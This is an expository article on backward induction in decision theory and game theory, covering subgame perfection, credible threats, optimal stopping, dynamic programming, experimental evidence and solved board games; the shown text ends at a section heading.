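# Backward Induction: Solving Sequential Decisions from the End, and Its Use in Planning Against Advanced AI

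## What backward induction is and what it assumes

Backward induction is a method for solving a finite sequence of decisions. It finds the best choice at each of the last decisions, uses those answers to settle the decisions just before them, and continues back to the start. Statisticians use it to work out when to stop a search, programmers use it to solve chess endgames, and economists use it to predict how firms or negotiators behave when each can see what the others have done. A few writers now apply it to decisions about advanced AI, such as when to launch a superintelligent system. The arithmetic is easy and hardly changes from one case to the next, but it is usually harder to tell whether a situation meets the method's assumptions.

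### One person, two decisions

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes someone who is going walking in the Lake District tomorrow, where it may rain. She can take a waterproof or leave it at home, and before deciding she can buy a newspaper and read the forecast. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 to her in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. These numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for a given agent. Buying the newspaper lowers her payoff by 1 in either weather.

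To compare options with uncertain outcomes, she also needs probabilities. Suppose the newspaper forecasts rain half the time. It rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of rain and 0.1 after a dry forecast, so the overall chance of rain is 0.45. She wants the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

A decision tree lays out every possible sequence of choices and chance events, and each point where someone chooses or chance acts is a node. This tree has four nodes where the walker chooses. One is the newspaper. The other three are all about the waterproof, because she may face that choice after a forecast of rain, after a dry forecast, or with no forecast at all. The waterproof comes last, so she solves it first:

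- After a forecast of rain, taking it gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10 and leaving it gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 19 = 7. She takes it.
- After a dry forecast, taking it gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.5 and leaving it gives 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.5. She leaves it.
- With no newspaper, taking it gives 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 15 = 12.75 and leaving it gives 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 20 = 13.25. She leaves it.

Now the newspaper. If she buys it, she ends up with a prospect worth 10 half the time and one worth 17.5 half the time, which averages 13.75. If she doesn't, she has 13.25. So she buys it and does what the forecast suggests. (The forecast improves her prospects by 1.5 before she pays for it. At a price of 2 she should have gone without.)

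In general, backward induction starts with the payoffs at every end point of the tree. It then takes a node that has only end points after it. If chance acts there, the procedure averages the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities; if someone chooses there, it selects the option that is best for that person. The resulting value replaces everything after the node, which becomes an end point of a smaller tree. These steps repeat until only the starting node remains. The value at a node is its continuation value, the expected payoff from there onward if all later choices are the ones the procedure selects.

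A more obvious way to solve the walker's problem is to list every complete plan and compare them. A strategy, in the technical sense, is a plan that specifies a choice at every node where the agent might have to move, including nodes that the plan's earlier choices rule out. With four yes-or-no choices she has sixteen strategies, but many differ only at nodes she never visits, so there are only six distinct courses of action.

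| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No newspaper, take the waterproof | 12.75 |
| No newspaper, leave it | 13.25 |
| Newspaper, take it whatever the forecast | 11.75 |
| Newspaper, leave it whatever the forecast | 12.25 |
| Newspaper, take it only after a forecast of rain | 13.75 |
| Newspaper, take it only after a dry forecast | 10.25 |

The best plan is the one that backward induction found, with the same value. This does not depend on the particular numbers. Any rival plan departs from the backward-induction choice at one or more nodes. Replacing its choice at the last of these nodes with the backward-induction choice cannot lower the plan's expected payoff, because that payoff is a weighted average over the branches, and improving one branch leaves the others unchanged. Repeating this at each earlier departure, working backward, turns the rival into the backward-induction plan after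 finitely many swaps, none of which lowers the expected payoff. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) states the result as an Optimality Principle for finite problems and proves it by induction on the number of stages left. Backward induction also takes much less work than comparing every strategy. With thirty yes-or-no nodes, it needs only thirty comparisons, while there are over a billion strategies.

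Battigalli adds the condition, though, that the agent's preferences must be consistent over time. Maximizing expected payoff meets this condition, but many reasonable-sounding rules don't. Suppose the walker wants the highest expected payoff but refuses to run more than a 7 percent risk of being out in the rain without her waterproof. Judged in advance, the plan of following the forecast is acceptable, because it leaves her exposed only when a dry forecast turns out wrong, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent. But once she has read a dry forecast, her risk is 10 percent, and her rule requires her to carry the waterproof. Working backward, she foresees that she would carry it whatever the forecast, so she doesn't buy the newspaper and carries the waterproof anyway, for an expected payoff of 12.75. Comparing complete plans and using backward induction therefore give different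 answers, even though the weather and the payoffs are the same.

This walker lacks a property that Huntley and Troffaes call subtree perfectness. A way of choosing has this property if the part of its solution that covers any later piece of the tree is also what the agent would choose if that piece were the whole problem. They prove that subtree perfectness is sufficient but not necessary for backward induction to find the best complete plans. Backward induction also finds them under some weaker rules, including rules under which the agent cannot rank every pair of options.

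Battigalli treats working backward as a more basic idea of rational planning than comparing whole plans, though the two agree when preferences are consistent. On this view, a planner predicts by introspection what she will do at each later node and chooses her current action based on those predictions, much as she would if another person were making the later choices.

### A threat that nobody would carry out

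With several decision-makers, the diagram becomes a game tree. Each end point carries one payoff per player, and whoever moves at a node picks what is best for themselves. The standard small example comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. A firm is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, has a monopoly. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, and both get 2, or fight a price war, and both get 0. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, points out that only each firm's ranking of the three outcomes matters, not the exact numbers.

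The incumbent moves last. Once the entrant is in, accommodating gives the incumbent 2 and fighting gives it 0, so it accommodates. We then replace its node with the payoff pair (2, 2). The entrant gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters.

The incumbent would much prefer the entrant to stay out, so it might threaten to fight anyone who enters. If the entrant believes the threat, it stays out. The strategies "stay out" and "fight if there is entry" also pass the usual test for a stable outcome. They form a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The entrant gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering. The incumbent gets 5, and would still get 5 if it planned to accommodate instead, because nobody enters and the plan is never used. The game therefore has two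 equilibria, "enter, accommodate" and "stay out, fight", and in the second the entrant is deterred by a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out.

The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Backward Induction* explain how such a plan can pass the Nash test. The test applies to whole strategies at the start of the game, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An outcome behind an unvisited node has probability zero, so players can plan any action there, however absurd, without lowering their expected payoff. But the node has probability zero only because of the absurd plan. If the entrant comes in anyway, entry no longer has probability zero, and fighting costs the incumbent 2.

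A threat or promise is credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time came. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and illustrates it with a Cold War game with the same structure. The Soviet Union decides whether to attack Western Europe, and the United States decides whether to respond with nuclear or conventional weapons. In one Nash equilibrium, the threat of a nuclear response deters the attack. But the United States gets 0 from a nuclear response and 1 from a conventional one, so it would not carry out the threat after an attack. Under backward induction, the Soviet Union therefore attacks.

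The incumbent does badly because it remains free to choose later. It would benefit from a commitment, a step taken now that removes or penalises a later choice. If it could sign a contract that made accommodating ruinous, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 5. Kamiński's examples of commitment are Hernán Cortés burning his ships in Mexico and the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody could switch off. Commitment can also hurt the player who makes it. In a version of matching pennies from MIT OpenCourseWare, one player shows heads or tails and the other wins by matching it, so the player who commits first always loses.

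Selten ruled out equilibria that rest on bad plans for unvisited nodes by applying the Nash test to every subgame. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at one node and can be treated as a game of its own. The entry game has two, the whole game and the part that begins with the incumbent's choice. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone in any subgame (Selten's Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, 1994). "Enter, accommodate" meets this condition. "Stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game but isn't subgame perfect, because the incumbent would do better in the smaller subgame by accommodating. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) describes the purpose as excluding irrational behaviour in parts of a game that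 play never reaches.

Subgame perfection rules out more than non-credible threats. Kamiński imagines a man with a gun who promises to shoot himself unless a passer-by gives him $100, and who could also shoot himself after getting the money. In one Nash equilibrium, the passer-by refuses, the man does nothing, and he plans to shoot himself if she pays. That plan isn't a threat, since he wants her to pay. It can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because she never pays, so he never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection excludes it because it also requires his choice to be the best one for him if she did pay.

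Kamiński notes that backward induction and subgame perfection always pick out the same strategies in finite games with perfect information. Every backward induction solution is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. One can also prove this directly with the swapping argument from the walker's problem, holding the other players' strategies fixed. Subgame perfection also applies when players move simultaneously at some stage and there is no single best choice to write in. Selten's lecture is about games of that kind.

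### The assumptions

Seven assumptions have gone into these solutions.

1. The sequence has a known end.
2. The agents know the payoffs at every end point, other people's as well as their own.
3. The game has perfect information, which means that whoever moves knows everything that has happened so far.
4. Nobody forgets what they earlier did or knew.
5. Each agent ranks the outcomes in the same way when the moment comes as when making the plan.
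6. Everyone who moves later will choose what is best for themselves, and those who move earlier can count on it.
7. What someone chooses now has no bearing on what others have already predicted about that choice, or on what they did because of the prediction.

Without a known end, backward induction has no last node to start from, and checking a plan one node at a time can fail. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person chooses "good" or "bad" every day forever and receives 1 if every choice is good and 0 otherwise. If the plan is to choose bad every day, switching to good on any one day gains nothing, because the later choices are still bad. The plan therefore passes the check even though it gives the lowest possible payoff. If there were a last day, backward induction would rule this plan out, because after an unbroken run of good choices, choosing good on that day gives 1 and choosing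 bad gives 0, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day. The example is somewhat pathological. Battigalli notes that the one-node-at-a-time check remains reliable in most endless games of interest, such as bargaining where the players discount later payoffs in the standard way, although there is still no last node from which to work backward.

Perfect information lets backward induction find an answer for each node separately. A player who cannot tell which of two nodes she is at has to choose based on the probability of each, and those probabilities depend on earlier moves that the procedure has not yet reached. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) illustrates this with games played with a chess clock, where a player can prepare during the opponent's turn without using their own clock time. Ordinary backward induction solves the game, including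 thinking time, if both players can see how far the other's preparation has got, but it generally doesn't if each player's preparation is private.

The assumption that players remember gets less attention because most models satisfy it automatically. In Selten's multistage games, everyone sees all earlier choices, so forgetting is not an issue. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that when players remember, a theorist can describe a strategy as a separate choice at each node, as backward induction does, without essential loss.

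Economists have argued most over the assumption that later movers are rational. In the entry game, the entrant only has to be confident that the incumbent prefers 2 to 0 and will act on it. With three moves in a row, the first mover must also be confident that the second mover is confident about the third. Longer games add more layers of confidence, so MIT OpenCourseWare bases the method on common knowledge that every player will act rationally at every later node, even at nodes that rational players would never visit. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) It is a puzzle whether a player can coherently hold that belief at a node that only an irrational move could have reached, although Robert Aumann proved that, under a precise definition, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome.

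One can use the procedure without this assumption. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should treat a game like the walker's problem, assigning a probability to every later choice by any player and then working backward. An entrant who thinks the incumbent will fight with probability p expects 2(1 − p) from entering, and should enter if p is below one half. This calculation doesn't require the incumbent to be rational, but the answer now depends on where p comes from, and backward induction cannot supply it.

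The final assumption, so natural that few textbooks list it, is that players treat earlier moves as fixed. When the incumbent decides whether to fight, for example, it takes entry as given. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, observe that this lets the method discard the past and look only at the remaining tree. They agree that a present choice cannot cause a past event, but they object that the two may still be linked. If the earlier player is a good enough predictor, then had the later player been going to choose differently, the earlier one would have foreseen it and acted differently too. In one of their examples, Peter can trust Mary or not. If he does, she can repay the trust, which leaves each of them with 1, or abuse it, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction she would abuse it, so he doesn't trust her and both get 0. If both take it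 for granted that Peter foresees her choice, abuse is not a possible outcome, because he would never have given her the chance, and they get 1 each. Huntley and Troffaes make a related assumption for a single agent, that her decision does not affect how she assesses the state of the world. For example, whether she packs the waterproof does not change how likely she thinks rain is.

### When the best choice is a tie

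The procedure described so far doesn't specify what to do when two options at a node are equally good. For one person with consistent preferences, the choice makes no difference, because either option leaves the same value to carry back. With two players, one may be indifferent between options that matter a great deal to the other. In one of Seven's examples, the first player can stop and take 2, or pass the move to a second player, who gets 3 either way but whose choice gives the first player either 0 or 3. The first player should stop if the second would choose the option that gives the first player 0, and pass otherwise. Both outcomes are backward-induction solutions. If the second player can randomize, there is a range of solutions, and the first player passes whenever the chance of getting 3 is above two thirds.

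For such cases, Kamiński says to run the procedure separately for each tied option and keep all the results, but this leaves the first player without advice. Seven examines several rules under which a player prepares for the worst outcome a later tie could produce. Under all of them, the first player in this example stops and takes the 2. Such rules are additions to backward induction, and a player with reason to expect goodwill would do better to ignore them.

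### A short history

Arthur Cayley solved a search problem by working backward in 1875. Many textbooks credit the method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who proved a theorem about chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's German paper and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo was mostly interested in how many moves a forced win can take, and his argument relied on the fact that a player who can win never needs to let a position repeat. The earliest proof by backward induction they could identify is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Kuhn was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction, in 1953, which may be where the confusion started. Kuhn also put von Neumann's very complicated formulation into a clearer and more general form. In the same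 decade, Richard Bellman developed the method for a single decision-maker under the name dynamic programming, and Trockel compares solving the entry game to finding an optimum by dynamic programming. Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, in a German article about competition between a few large firms. According to Econlib, he later recalled having had no idea that people would cite the article almost exclusively for that definition. By 1981, Selten and Rosenthal had each published games in which backward induction gives an answer that hardly anyone would want to follow.

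## Deciding when to stop searching

Backward induction is simplest when one person decides alone, knows the odds and has a fixed deadline. Suppose someone has to sell a house by Friday evening and will get one offer a day from Monday. Each offer lapses at the end of its day. The offers fall on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the seller wants the highest expected price. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, because the only choice each day is whether to stop or go on. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) traces this version to Leo Moser, who published it in 1956.

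On Friday the seller must accept any offer, which is worth 0.5 on average. On Thursday she should therefore accept only an offer above 0.5. Half of the possible offers are that good, and they average 0.75. The other half of the time she waits and gets an average of 0.5 on Friday. Before she sees Thursday's offer, she can expect 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, so on Wednesday she should accept only an offer above 0.625.

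The same step works for every earlier day. Let V be the continuation value of rejecting today's offer. The offer beats V with probability 1 − V, and offers that beat it average (1 + V)/2. With probability V the offer falls short, and she keeps V by waiting. Before today's offer arrives, her expected price is

(1 − V) × (1 + V)/2 + V × V = (1 + V²)/2.

| Day | Accept an offer above | Expected price before the offer arrives |
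|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thursday | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Wednesday | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| Tuesday | 0.695 | 0.742 |
| Monday | 0.742 | 0.775 |

The seller should accept an offer only if it beats the continuation value, which is what she can expect to get by waiting. That value falls as the week goes on, so she should turn down 0.7 on Monday but accept it on Tuesday. Even if she follows this rule, she has a 16 percent chance of reaching Friday and having to accept whatever she is offered. If she could go back to earlier offers, she would wait for all five and take the best, which averages 0.833.

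Without a deadline, backward induction has no last day to start from. If waiting were also free, the searcher should hold out for an offer arbitrarily close to 1. Ferguson describes a standard remedy of charging her a cost c for each offer. Her position is then the same every morning, so the value of continuing, V, must satisfy V = (1 + V²)/2 − c, which gives V = 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per offer, she holds out for 0.8. Being able to return to a rejected offer wouldn't help her in this version, because every offer she rejected was below 0.8 and her threshold doesn't change.

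### Cayley's lottery and the secretary problem

Moser was reviving a forgotten puzzle that Cayley had set in *Problems and Solutions* in 1875. A lottery has n tickets of known values. A player draws a ticket, looks at it, and may draw again from the remaining tickets, up to k draws in all. The prize is the value of the last ticket drawn. Cayley asked what the lottery is worth to someone who plays as well as possible.

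His example has four tickets, worth £1, £2, £3 and £4. With one draw, the player expects £2.50. With two, the player compares the first ticket with the average of the other three. After a 1 the others average £3, and after a 2 they average £2.67, so the player draws again in both cases. After a 3 the others average only £2.33, so the player keeps the 3, and would also keep a 4. The lottery is then worth (3 + 2.67 + 3 + 4)/4, or about £3.17. With three draws the player should give up even a 3, because two more draws from 1, 2 and 4 are worth about £3.17, and the value of the lottery rises to £3.54. With four draws the player can continue until the 4 turns up.

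Cayley's lottery puzzle isn't a secretary problem by Ferguson's definition, although some accounts describe it as one. Ferguson's definition requires the payoff to depend on the observations only through their relative ranks, but Cayley's player sees amounts of money and is paid in them. In the secretary problem, which became popular around 1960, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer learns only how each applicant ranks against those already seen, and succeeds only by hiring the best of them all.

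Backward induction also solves the secretary problem. Only an applicant who is the best so far is worth accepting. If there are four applicants and the j-th is the best so far, that applicant is the best overall with probability j/4.

- If the employer reaches the fourth applicant, the chance of success is 1/4.
- The third, if best so far, offers a 3/4 chance, so the employer accepts. Before that interview the chance of success is 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 5/12.
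- The second, if best so far, offers 1/2, which beats 5/12, so the employer accepts. Before that interview the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/12 = 11/24.
- The first offers only 1/4, so the employer rejects the first applicant, however impressive.

With many applicants, the best rule is to reject roughly the first 37 percent (more exactly, a fraction 1/e, where e is about 2.718) and then take the next one who is better than everyone before. This picks the best applicant about 37 percent of the time. The rule is bad for most real searches. If the best applicant is among those rejected at the start, which also happens about 37 percent of the time, nobody later qualifies and the employer ends up with whoever comes last.

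Ferguson applies the theory to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who considered eleven women when looking for a second wife and married the fifth. With eleven candidates, the rule is to pass over four and start choosing at the fifth. But Kepler broke most of the theory's assumptions. He interviewed all eleven and went back to the fourth on his friends' advice. She turned him down because he had waited too long.

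### The Bellman equation

The house sale, the lottery and the secretary problem all repeat one calculation. Bellman's dynamic programming expresses it as a general equation, which for a problem with a fixed number of stages reads

V(t, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(t + 1, s′) ].

Here t is the current stage, a is an available action, and the state s is everything about the present situation that affects what can still happen. Taking action a in state s brings an immediate payoff of r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). V(t + 1, s′) is the continuation value in that new state. The sign Σ adds up these values over all possible new states, weighted by their probabilities, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. V is zero after the last stage, so the calculation starts there.

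In the house sale, the state is today's offer, x. If the seller accepts, she receives x and the problem ends. If she rejects it, she receives nothing today, so the sum becomes the average value of facing tomorrow's offer, which is called the continuation value. Under the equation, her best choice is the option with the larger value.

Bellman justified the equation with what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal plan must be optimal for the resulting state. The seller's best decision on Wednesday can therefore be calculated from Wednesday's state, without considering how the seller reached it. The walker who refused to accept more than a 7 percent risk of getting wet violated the principle, and so would a seller whose preferences changed during the week.

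### How the number of states grows

The state has to include everything that affects the decision, and it is easy to leave something out. Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Search with Planning*, give the example of an oil company exploring a site in three stages. Each stage costs 10 and yields either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the company can keep its best result so far. Suppose it has something worth 70 before the last stage. Going on is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 10 = 75, so it should continue. But if it would first have to pay another 10 for access to the last stage, going on is worth only 65, and it should stop. The stage and the best result are the same in both cases, so the state must also record which stages the company has already paid to reach.

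The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In Cayley's lottery, each ticket adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it has been drawn. Four tickets allow 2⁴ = 16 sets of remaining tickets, twenty allow about a million, and forty about a trillion. A player who may keep drawing to the end could need a continuation value for each set. Moser's version avoids this because past offers carry no information about later ones.

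Many practical variables, such as savings or interest rates, take more than two values. If each takes 100, two variables give 10,000 states, five give ten billion and ten give 10²⁰. A computer that handled a billion states per second would need ten seconds for one stage of the five-variable problem and about 3,000 years for one stage of the ten-variable problem. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality.

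The problem is harder when the odds are uncertain. If the seller doesn't know what offers are likely, she learns something about future offers from each one she sees, so the state has to include her beliefs. The same is true of someone who tests a dangerous technology before deciding whether to launch it. *Has dynamic programming improved decision making? (2018)* points out that many real decisions are too vague to write down as states, probabilities and payoffs, and faster computers don't fix that. Its examples of success are cases where someone managed to write the decision down in those terms.

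### What people do

The American game show *The Price Is Right* includes a stopping problem with known odds and large prizes. In a round called the Showcase Showdown, three contestants take turns at a wheel marked with the multiples of 5 up to 100. Each spins once and may then spin again and add the two results. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. The game has several players, but each only has to decide whether to stop after one spin.

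The third contestant's choice is almost always obvious, since anyone who is behind should spin again. We can work out the other contestants' choices for a simplified wheel with no ties or bonus prizes, writing a score as a fraction x of 100. A later contestant fails to beat x only if the first spin falls below x, which has probability x, and the second spin then leaves the total too low or takes it over 100, which also has probability x. A score of x therefore beats one later contestant with probability x² and two with probability x⁴. If the first contestant stops at 60, they win about 13 percent of the time. Spinning again raises this to about 18 percent, even though it usually takes the total over 100. With only one opponent left, stopping at 60 would win 36 percent of the time and spinning again only 26 percent.

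In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues calculated the exact thresholds for the real wheel and its bonus prizes. The first contestant should stop at 70 or more, and the second should stop at 60 or more if ahead of the first. They then used a fan-edited website to collect the results of 10,071 rounds broadcast between 1979 and 2021. After excluding the obvious choices, they had 14,559 decisions by first and second contestants.

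Most of these decisions were easy, and the overall error rates were only 6.6 percent for first contestants and 4.1 percent for second contestants. Close to the thresholds, the rates were 27.1 and 20.5 percent. First contestants almost always erred by stopping too soon. When they spun 60 or 65, they stopped more than half the time. With a final worth $30,000, stopping at 60 cost $1,189 in expected winnings and stopping at 65 cost $393.

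First contestants may stop early because they would rather lose to someone else's score than knock themselves out by going over 100. This fear should affect second contestants too. An earlier study with a much smaller sample favoured this explanation, but it had too few informative decisions by second contestants to test it. Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that second contestants stopped less often than a model with this fear predicted. Random mistakes also left most of the first contestants' early stopping unexplained.

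A model in which some contestants think only about beating the next person fitted both groups well. Looking only one opponent ahead makes no difference to second contestants, because their next opponent is also the last. In the best fit, 41 percent of decisions were made this way, and the estimated share fell from 65 percent in the earliest seasons to 18 percent in the latest. Each contestant plays only once, so if this was learning, it came from watching others or reading about the game. In the house sale, looking only one day ahead would mean accepting any offer above 0.5 from Monday on, which lowers the expected price from 0.775 to 0.734.

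The evidence for short-sightedness is good but indirect, since nobody observed what the contestants were thinking. Klein Teeselink and colleagues acknowledge that first contestants may instead have expected their opponents to make more mistakes than they did, which would also make stopping early look better.

An experiment without opponents removes that possibility. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave people a dollar to split between an immediate withdrawal at a known return and a risky project. In one version, withdrawn money grew to 1.5 times its value, while the project returned either 2.2 times the investment or some lower amount, with equal probability. After seeing the project's return, participants could refuse it and take back what they had invested. The lower return never exceeded the original investment, so it should not have affected how much anyone invested.

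About 60 percent of participants nevertheless invested less when the lower return was worse, even though they almost never accepted that return later. They showed almost no sign of learning over twenty rounds. The analysis left out people who had repeatedly chosen the smaller of two payoffs. Among the remaining participants who also passed a separate test of basic rationality, close to 90 percent made the mistake, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

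In the best-fitting model, people expect their later selves to choose wrongly some of the time, especially when the options are close in value. This is closer to the mistaken expectations that may have affected the game-show contestants than to ignoring everything beyond the next step. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall advises planning future choices before thinking about what to do today.

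## Chess endgames, checkers and strictly opposed players

Backward induction has had some of its greatest successes in board games, even though an opponent makes half of the later choices and people find it hard to predict even their own. In chess, checkers and similar games, whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. A player who works backward can therefore guarantee a certain result without predicting what the opponent will do.

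### Zermelo's theorem

Zermelo's theorem applies to finite two-player games with perfect information and no chance events, where either one player wins or the game is a draw. In every such game, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or both players can force at least a draw. A player can force a result if they have a strategy that achieves it whatever the other player does.

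Apt and Simon, in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, give a short proof that begins with games without draws. Call the players White and Black. If the game is already over, one of them has won, so the theorem holds. Otherwise, suppose the theorem holds for all smaller games, and let White move first. Each of White's moves leads to a smaller game, which either White or Black can win by force. If White can win at least one of these games, White moves into it and wins. If not, Black can win all of them, so Black wins whatever White does. The theorem therefore holds for the larger game too, and by induction for every finite game without draws.

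We can extend this result to games with draws by applying it twice. If we count every draw as a win for Black, the result shows that either White can force a real win or Black can force at least a draw. If we instead count every draw as a win for White, it shows that either Black can force a real win or White can force at least a draw. So if neither player can force a real win, both can force at least a draw.

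The theorem doesn't show which of the three cases holds, and a player who knows the case may still not know which moves to make. In the board game Hex, for example, the first player can force a win, but on large boards nobody knows how.

Zermelo did not state the theorem formally. Apt and Simon credit the first rigorous statement and proof to the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár, in 1928–29. In Schwalbe and Walker's translation, Zermelo asks whether a position can have an objective value that doesn't depend on psychological notions such as the "perfect player". The result a player can force is such a value, because it doesn't depend on how well the opponent plays.

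Ewerhart points out in *Backward Induction and the Game-Theoretic Analysis of Chess* that chess is, strictly speaking, an infinite game, so backward induction doesn't directly apply. Under the traditional rules, players could repeat positions forever if neither claimed a draw. The theorem still holds if an endless game counts as a draw, but finding the value of a position then requires a method that can handle loops.

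### Retrograde analysis

Retrograde analysis is such a method. It works on positions instead of sequences of moves, which also saves effort, because many sequences lead to the same position. A position includes whose turn it is. For chess, the procedure is as follows:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a lost position, since the opponent will then be the one to move there.
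3. Mark a position as lost if the player to move has legal moves but all of them lead to won positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

A small take-away game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing 1, 3 or 4 counters from a pile of ten. Whoever takes the last counter wins, so an empty pile is lost for the player to move, like a checkmate. A player facing 1, 3 or 4 counters can take them all, so those piles are won. A player facing 2 can only take 1, which leaves the opponent a won pile of 1, so 2 is lost. Later rounds classify the larger piles in the same way.

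| Round | Newly marked lost | Newly marked won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8, 10 |
| 4 | 9 | none |

The first player can therefore force a win from ten counters by taking 1 or 3, which leaves a lost pile of 9 or 7. Taking 4 would be a mistake, because the opponent could take 4 more and leave 2.

If players may also pass, the first round is unchanged, but a player facing 2 counters no longer has to take 1 and lose. Passing leaves a pile of 2, which has no mark, so step 3 doesn't apply and the procedure stops. Every pile except 0, 1, 3 and 4 is a draw, because a player in danger of losing can pass forever. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Kalmár characterised a player's winning positions in essentially this way, as the smallest set of positions that steps like 2 and 3 cannot enlarge.

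### Solved games

Programmers have used retrograde analysis to build tables that give the value of every chess position with only a few pieces left. They start with the fewest pieces, so that every capture leads to an ending they have already solved. Promoting a pawn doesn't change the number of pieces, so among endings with the same number of pieces, they solve those with fewer pawns first.

The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, including the kings. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the first publicly accessible seven-piece set took up about 140 terabytes in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later produced the first free set, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Their set takes up a little over 18 terabytes.

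With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes how the physicist Marc Bourzutschky solved a useful part of them. His tables cover positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, except in some very lopsided endings. Neither pawn can promote until something is captured, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already solved, so the tables avoid most of the work on promotions. They contain only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games have such a pair of pawns. One table confirms that Garry Kasparov had only one drawing move in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match. Analysts had needed about thirty years to establish this.

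In May 2026 de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, presented a program that can in principle produce all the eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. It had completed two of the 2,520 tables. One, for four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours and 40 minutes, but the largest would take weeks. De Man doesn't expect a full set before the end of 2030. The full set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he thinks the main difficulty is finding someone to host it.

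Whole games have far more positions, but proving a game's value doesn't require examining them all. Suppose White has found a move that secures a draw and is considering another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without looking at Black's other replies. Alpha-beta search applies this shortcut throughout the tree. With b moves per turn and d turns, a full search covers about b^d positions, while alpha-beta covers only about b^(d/2) if it always tries the best move first. With ten moves per turn and twenty turns, this reduces 10²⁰ positions to about 10¹⁰.

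In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) combined both methods. They used retrograde analysis to find the value of all 39 trillion checkers positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached those positions, which happens fairly quickly because players must capture when they can. They needed to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings to show that checkers is a draw when both sides play their best.

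Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw. He first used an existing Othello program to estimate the values of nearly three million early positions. From these, he selected 2,587 whose estimated values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. He checked them by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and all 2,587 estimates were correct.

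| Game | Possible positions | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | Value of every position |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Value of every position |
| Chess with eight pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Value of a little over 1 percent of positions |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | A draw, with a strategy that never loses |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | A draw, with a strategy that never loses |
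| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | Value of the starting position unknown |

Researchers call a game strongly solved if they know the value of every position that can arise. Checkers and Othello are only weakly solved, which means researchers know the value of the starting position and a strategy that achieves it.

### A guarantee against any opponent

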